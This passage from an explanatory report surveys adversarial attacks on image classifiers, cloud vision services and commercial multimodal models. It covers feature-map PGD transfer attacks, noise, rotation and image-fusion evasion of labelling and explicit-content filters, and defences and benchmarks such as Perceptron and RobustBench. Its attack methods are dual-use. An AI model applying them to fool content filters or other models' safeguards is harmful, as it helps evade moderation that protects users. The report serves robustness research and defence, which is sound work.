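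Google's labels didn't match those in the datasets, so the researchers treated its answers on the unaltered images as correct. The baseline is therefore 100% by definition, and any change of top label counts as an error, even from one reasonable description to another. Still, a text reader that misses 96% of the words it read in the unaltered images is clearly failing. The result is good evidence that one perturbation can harm several kinds of model at once, but both papers report the same Google figures, so the second is not a replication.

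### Adding a feature-map loss to PGD

X-Lab's Beijing group developed a different transfer attack and first presented it at DEF CON China on 31 May 2019. Liu published the details in January 2020, and Hao (2020) presented the attack at Black Hat Asia that year in *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*.

The attacker starts with ResNet-152, a public ImageNet classifier, and queries the service for labels. All the layers stay fixed except the last, which the attacker retrains on those labels to answer one question: cat or not? The training images are the same ones the attacker will alter. The attacker then runs PGD on this substitute with the loss

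L = class loss + β · ‖F(x') − F(x)‖₂

where F is the output of the last convolutional layer. Raising the first term, borrowed from C&W, pushes the substitute towards a wrong label. Raising the second moves the image's high-level features away from the original ones, in the hope that the service relies on similar features. The whole process takes two queries per image, presumably one to get the label and one to submit the altered picture.

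In tests with 100 cat pictures from ImageNet, Liu reported an escape rate of over 90% on the four services, though the same paper elsewhere gives the figure as "almost 90%". The escape rate is the share of altered images that a service no longer labels correctly. Hao reported that attacking several public networks at once, a standard way to improve transfer, gave escape rates below 50% on Amazon, Google and Clarifai.

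These comparisons are probably unfair because the attacks changed the images by different amounts. Liu measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20·log₁₀(255/r), where r is the root-mean-square change per pixel value. He accepted anything above 20 decibels. At 20 decibels, r is 25.5 grey levels, which is more than dispersion reduction allowed for any pixel. The rival attack on several networks reached 42.5 decibels after 200 steps, where r is about 2. Ordinary PGD also changed the image less than the new attack at the same step size, as measured by PSNR. Some of the new attack's advantage may therefore come from changing the image more.

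### Noise, rotation and blended images

The group achieved its highest escape rates without a substitute model. In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations: A Forgotten Battlefield*, Goodman and Wei (2019) used changes that anyone can make with a few lines of image-processing code.

They tried four simple changes at four settings each:

- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel value.
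- Salt-and-pepper noise turned between 1% and 4% of the values fully dark or fully bright.
- Rotation turned the picture by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees and filled the empty edges with black.
- Monochromatization kept only the red, green or blue channel, or converted the picture to grey.

They also introduced "image fusion", which blends the original image O with an unrelated background B as αO + (1 − α)B. The test again used 100 cat pictures, and an attack counted as successful if the service's top label was not "cat".

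| Service | Unaltered cats labelled correctly | Escape rate, simple changes | Escape rate, image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

Attacks with both kinds of noise succeeded about 100% of the time on every service except Amazon's. Goodman and Wei guessed that Amazon cleaned up images before classifying them, but could not check this.

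Microsoft's service had already failed on 42 of the 100 unaltered cats, so the attacks raised its error rate by only 58 points to reach 100%, compared with a 95-point rise for Google. Some of those 42 failures may not have been mistakes, because a service can return several correct labels and "cat" need not come first. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a baseball that Amazon's service labelled "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Goodman and Wei's rule would count that as a failure.

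The changes are also plainly visible. Rotating a cat picture 180 degrees, for example, turns the cat upside down. Image fusion's escape rate was close to 100% when α, the cat picture's share of the blend, was between 0.1 and 0.2, and it fell as α rose. Goodman and Wei point out that a person can still see the cat, which is true of their examples, but a service that names the background instead has described most of the image.

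The study therefore shows that these services were vulnerable to crude changes. That matters for a content filter, since someone trying to get a picture past it may not care whether the picture looks damaged. Vulnerability to changes that people can't see is a different finding, and the two sets of escape rates shouldn't be compared.

### The defences

Goodman and Wei couldn't retrain the commercial models, so they tested two defences on a model they trained themselves. They trained VGG-19, another public network, to tell apart four ImageNet classes (tench, goldfish, white shark and cat), using 1,300 training images and 50 test images for each. One defence, data augmentation, added randomly rotated, greyed, flipped, cropped and filtered copies to the training data. It lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.5%. The other cleaned up each input before classification,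 mainly by applying a median filter and converting the image to grey.

| Change to the image | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 60% | 80% |
| Rotation | 70% | 80% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50% | 95% |
| Monochromatization | 40% | 80% |
| Image fusion | 25% | 40% |

The median filter, the same operation as AdvBox's spatial smoothing, suits salt-and-pepper noise. It did not help against rotation, where all the improvement came from augmentation. Image fusion reduced the undefended model's accuracy to the level of random guessing, which is 25% for four equally common classes.

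These defences worked fairly well against the changes they were designed for. The tests provide little evidence of how they would perform in a commercial service with thousands of labels, and none of how they would perform against an attacker who adapts to them. Liu recommended adversarial training, JPEG compression and random resizing against the feature-map attack but reported no measurements of their effectiveness.

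### An independent test in 2022

Mao and colleagues later tested transfer attacks on cloud services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu itself. They combined substitute models, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings and made 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks. To avoid the problem with "Baseball", they matched each service's labels to the right class by hand and accepted any sufficiently confident match.

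Averaged over the ResNet substitutes, the attacks caused misclassification 23.2% of the time on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on Amazon and 6.4% on Alibaba. These averages include weak attacks, so they are consistent with a peak of 90%, and they suggest how well an attacker without X-Lab's tuning might do.

Mao and colleagues also built substitutes Liu's way, retraining only the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet. For attacks meant only to cause a wrong answer, these did about two percentage points worse than substitutes trained from scratch. This counts against X-Lab's explanation, because the retrained substitutes should have done better if shared public extractors were the main reason for transfer.

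The L2 size of the perturbation mattered much more, with a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate. Mao and colleagues then moved every pixel value up or down at random by a tenth of the full range, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the substitute. This method used no gradients, but it fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time and Baidu's 36.7%. A change of that size has a PSNR of about 20 decibels, Liu's limit for acceptable quality. Large perturbations may therefore explain part of what X-Lab attributed to shared features.

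### Transfer attacks on multimodal models, 2025 and 2026

Recent research has moved from labelling services to commercial multimodal models, which take images and text and respond in text. The attacks still use public substitutes, often versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They have a harder goal, which is to make the hidden model describe a target picture when it is shown a different one. The attacker alters the second picture until the substitutes produce similar features for both. A judge model then compares the descriptions of the two pictures, and a similarity score of about 0.5 out of 1 counts as success.

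An attack's success rate can go out of date within a year. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported a rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in the title of their 2025 paper on M-Attack. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran M-Attack on newer commercial models in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, and it succeeded between 23% and 49% of the time. Their own attack reached 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6.

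Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. But the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either, according to *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The attack in that paper averaged 77.1% on ten leading commercial models.

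The most recent tests come from a group led by Xiaojun Jia at Nanyang Technological University (not X-Lab's Yunhan Jia). Their August 2026 paper, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), describes attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of images for each. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 16 grey levels, the same limit as dispersion reduction. Success rates ranged from 55.7% to 81.2% and averaged 66.7%.

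They also tested input filters on six slightly older commercial models. A median filter, the kind Goodman and Wei had used, cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 60.5%, and the best of the six filters cut it to 58.7%. Keeping a model's weights private is still not enough to protect it. However, these tests differed from X-Lab's in products, attacks and measures of success, and X-Lab's 2019 escape rates do not describe today's services.

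## The Perceptron benchmark of 2019 and what became of the tools

The success rates of X-Lab's attacks are hard to compare because the attacks changed images by different amounts. Perceptron, a benchmark whose GitHub repository the group created on 28 May 2019, alters an image until a model fails and reports the size of the smallest alteration it found. The larger that alteration, the more robust the model is on that image.

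The documentation of the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark presents it as an improvement on CleverHans, Foolbox, IBM's ART and AdvBox. It includes a table that compares tools on six properties but omits AdvBox. The table marks Perceptron as having all six properties, Foolbox four, and CleverHans and ART one each. As in AdvBox's white paper, the developers chose the properties themselves.

### The four choices in a test

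A Perceptron user chooses a model, a metric, a criterion and a distance. The "metric" is, confusingly, the way of altering the image, such as an attack or a type of noise. The distance measures how large the alteration is.

The criterion defines what counts as a failure. A classifier can fail by giving any wrong label, by dropping the original label from its top k answers, or by assigning that label a probability below a set level. A detector can fail by no longer detecting objects of a chosen class.

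The default distance is the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. The *Summary* page of the documentation also lists the mean absolute error, L-infinity and L0. L2 is missing, but the mean squared error is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, so the two rank perturbations in the same order for images of the same size.

One worked example in the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark tests YOLOv3 on a photograph of a car. The program loads the picture at 416×416 pixels and runs a version of the C&W attack. The attack succeeds when YOLOv3 no longer detects any car (class 2 in the COCO numbering). A user can run the test with a short Python script or a single command.

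The example is a poor model for careful measurement. Its description refers to the L2 version of C&W and the smallest L-infinity perturbation, but the code runs the L-infinity version and the program logs the mean squared error. An L-infinity attack keeps the largest change to any pixel small, but it may alter every pixel a little and so produce a larger mean squared error than an L2 attack would. The code also limits the attack's binary search to one step, which may find a perturbation that works but is unlikely to find the smallest.

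### Security and safety metrics

Perceptron separates deliberate attacks from disturbances that could happen by accident. Its *Security Metrics* page lists only two attacks, the L2 and L-infinity versions of C&W. AdvBox had ten attacks by the end of 2018, so Perceptron covered much less of what an attacker might try.

The *Safety Metrics* page lists ten disturbances: four types of noise, Gaussian blur, motion blur, brightness, reduced contrast, rotation, and "spatial" changes that combine rotation with shifts. Most of the tests strengthen the disturbance step by step until the model fails. The default is 10,000 levels for noise or blur and 1,000 for brightness, contrast or rotation. Because noise is random, some tests also use several patterns, with ten repetitions for salt-and-pepper noise.

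These tests measure whether a model's answer is stable, not whether it is correct. In another worked example, the small classifier VGG11 mislabels the original picture. The code uses that wrong label as its reference, and salt-and-pepper noise on just two pixels changes it to another wrong label. This is a valid measure of stability, but a model that gave every image the same label would get a perfect score.

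Perceptron also has wrappers for cloud services: Google's object detector, Google's SafeSearch filter for explicit images, and Baidu's pornography filter. Each has its own criterion for a successful attack. For example, an attack on Baidu's filter succeeds when the service rates an explicit picture as more likely to be normal than pornographic.

According to the documentation, the same code for an attack such as C&W can run on any platform, including a cloud service. But C&W needs gradients, which these services don't return, so it could work there only if the software estimated them from queries. The documentation's SafeSearch example instead uses contrast reduction, which needs only the service's output. The example tests ten levels of contrast, although it is described as a test of spatial shifts.

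### Verifiable bounds

For brightness, rotation and spatial changes, Perceptron offers a stronger result called a verifiable bound, a range of changes within which the model's answer on a given image provably stays the same. A bound might show that a network labels one photograph "cat" at every rotation from −4 to 7 degrees.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* that a finite number of tests can cover the infinitely many values an angle can take. Their tool, VeriVis, relies on the fact that an ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so many slightly different changes produce exactly the same image.

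Suppose a pixel has the value 200 and the program multiplies every value in the image by a factor c. For any c between 0.9975 and 1.0025, the result rounds back to 200. As c varies, the image changes only when some value rounds to a different whole number. There are 256 possible starting values and 256 possible results, so at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 factors need testing, however large the image is. (Pei and colleagues call this change "contrast", but it is "brightness" in Perceptron.) If the program instead adds a constant to every value, it needs only 511 tests, one for each whole number from −255 to 255.

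Rotation works in a similar way. Each pixel moves along an arc as the image turns, but its rounded position on the grid changes only at certain angles. For a 299×299 image and rotations of up to two degrees either way, Pei and colleagues calculated that at most 95,496 angles need testing. If the model's prediction is the same at all of them, no rotation in that range can change it. Without verification, Perceptron tries 1,000 angles by default, which would cover about 1% of them over the same range.

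VeriVis needs no access to a model's internals, so Pei and colleagues could test five commercial image-recognition services as well as ten networks. On average, only 31.7% of the test images passed.

Perceptron probably uses the same method, though this isn't explicit in its documentation. When the user turns on the "verify" option, the brightness and rotation tests ignore the chosen number of levels and presumably use what the documentation calls "the minimal step the verifiable metric requires".

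The proof also depends on rounding the altered image to whole colour values before it reaches the model. Without rounding, two factors that would produce the same 8-bit image can give the model different inputs, so 65,536 tests no longer cover every case. Perceptron's brightness example uses fractions between 0 and 1, and the documentation doesn't mention rounding them after the change. The mathematical idea is sound, but the documentation alone doesn't show that Perceptron's bounds are proven.

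The documentation warns users about leaving the option off. When it is off, the program tests evenly spaced values and may report a bound that is too wide. Suppose it tests every tenth of a degree, and the model fails only between 3.42 and 3.47 degrees. The model answers correctly at 3.4 and 3.5 degrees, so the program continues and might report that the model is robust up to six degrees.

Even a correct bound covers only one image and the type of change tested. The developers promised verifiable bounds for "security and safety properties", but the documentation describes the option only for safety metrics. Checking every case is impossible when an attacker can change each pixel separately, since even a 28×28 grey image has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions.

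Combining simple changes also quickly increases the number of images to test. Perceptron's spatial test allows shifts of up to five pixels in each direction, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 positions. Combined with the 95,496 rotations in the example above, that makes up to 11.6 million images. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) avoided testing the results one by one. They used sampling and optimisation to calculate linear bounds that contain every result of a combination of such changes.

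### The leaderboard and RobustBench

Perceptron's public *Leaderboard* contains only two comparisons, one for salt-and-pepper noise and one for rotation, followed by the words "Coming Soon". It has no results for the C&W attack, so it doesn't rank models by their resistance to deliberate attacks. The rotation comparison refers to a single test image, which is too little evidence for a general ranking.

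A successful attack proves that a model can fail at a given perturbation size, but a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. The smallest perturbation reported is therefore an upper limit on the model's robustness.

The linear classifier with 1,000 pixels from the start of the report shows how much a noise test can overstate robustness. Its score for the cat was 0.2, and every weight had a size of 0.01. The best attack cancels that score by changing each pixel by 0.02, because 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.2. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the typical shift grows with √1,000 instead of 1,000, and each pixel would have to change by about 0.63. A tester who used only noise would rate this model about 32 times as robust as it is. Noise is still the right test for a faulty camera sensor, but it is a poor measure of how well a model resists an attacker.

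RobustBench, a project begun in 2020, tried to solve this problem for image classifiers. In the *RobustBench* paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation and counted the images a model still classified correctly. The main CIFAR-10 leaderboard lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels out of 255.

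AutoAttack tests every model with the same four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, and the fourth is a black-box attack. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. None needs manual tuning, which removes one common way to make a defence look better than it is.

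Croce and colleagues also excluded three types of model from the leaderboard: those with zero gradients, those that make random choices when classifying, and those that run an optimisation for each input. These features often stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust. The rule against zero gradients would exclude thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences in AdvBox. The rules also exclude any sound defences of these types.

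RobustBench gave these figures in April 2026, the last two columns being the percentage of images classified correctly:

| Dataset and model | Without attack | Under the strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, top entry (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |

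The RobustBench figure for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, uses the same perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10, a model presented at a 2019 conference scores 59.53%, so the 45% that VentureBeat quoted as the state of the art in early 2020 was probably already out of date. Robustness has improved since then, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the top CIFAR-10 entry.

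AutoAttack's scores are upper limits too, so RobustBench also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for particular models. The second entry on the CIFAR-10 list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its defence. Another model fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mainly because the testers restarted the black-box attack 30 times.

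RobustBench is narrower than Perceptron in some ways. It covers only image classifiers, while Perceptron also has wrappers for four object detectors, including Google's. RobustBench has separate leaderboards for common corruptions, such as noise, which overlap with Perceptron's safety metrics. Its advantage is that its team tested many models, more than 120 by the time of the 2021 paper, and published the results.

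### The tools after 2020

Perceptron attracted little attention. As of March 2023, Ecosyste.ms had recorded 61 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and a last code upload on 8 August 2022. Perceptron's documentation still describes support for PaddlePaddle as "in progress".

AdvBox was much more popular, with about 1,400 stars. Its repository moved from Baidu's GitHub account to a separate account, advboxes, and the last upload was on 15 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. A single person or account made 300 of the project's 351 recorded code changes, according to another Ecosyste.ms entry. A bot that updates outdated dependencies submitted 36 of the 63 proposed changes.

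Even after those updates, the toolbox's list of required packages still specifies TensorFlow 1.10.1, a 2018 release, along with several packages that bring newer features to Python 2. To use the toolbox today, a developer would have to recreate an old software environment or rewrite parts of the code.

An undated review of AI tools on Edwin Wenink's website found AdvBox's documentation incomplete and not very user-friendly. Some of the attacks listed on its homepage were hard to find in the code, and the homepage for AdvDetect, the tool for spotting adversarial examples, was an empty file. The review praised the wide range of tutorials but judged Foolbox more comprehensive and better documented. Croce and colleagues complained that AdvBox, Foolbox and ART concentrated on attacks and didn't include up-to-date robust models.

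PaddlePaddle's developers now direct users to a different set of tools, called PaddleSleeve. According to the framework's security page, PaddleSleeve tests models against both adversarial examples and simulated natural conditions, much like Perceptron's security and safety metrics. It also includes adversarial training and checks whether a model leaks its training data. PaddleSleeve does much of what X-Lab's tools did, but the page doesn't mention AdvBox or Perceptron, so the overlap isn't evidence that it is based on their code.

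Tao Wei, the former head of X-Lab, has also left Baidu. By November 2025 he was vice-president and chief technology security officer of Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, and chairman of its subsidiary Ant Misuan, according to China Daily's *Ant Misuan* (2025). The subsidiary develops ways to compute on data while keeping it encrypted or otherwise protected.

Other researchers are still building the kind of general toolkit that Perceptron's developers had in mind. Rutkiewicz, Morgan and Rocki wrote in *AdvSecureNet* (December 2025) that no unified framework yet supported the full range of research on adversarial machine learning. Their project at the University of Zurich extended an existing image-classification toolkit to object detectors, including attacks with adversarial patches, and to large language models.
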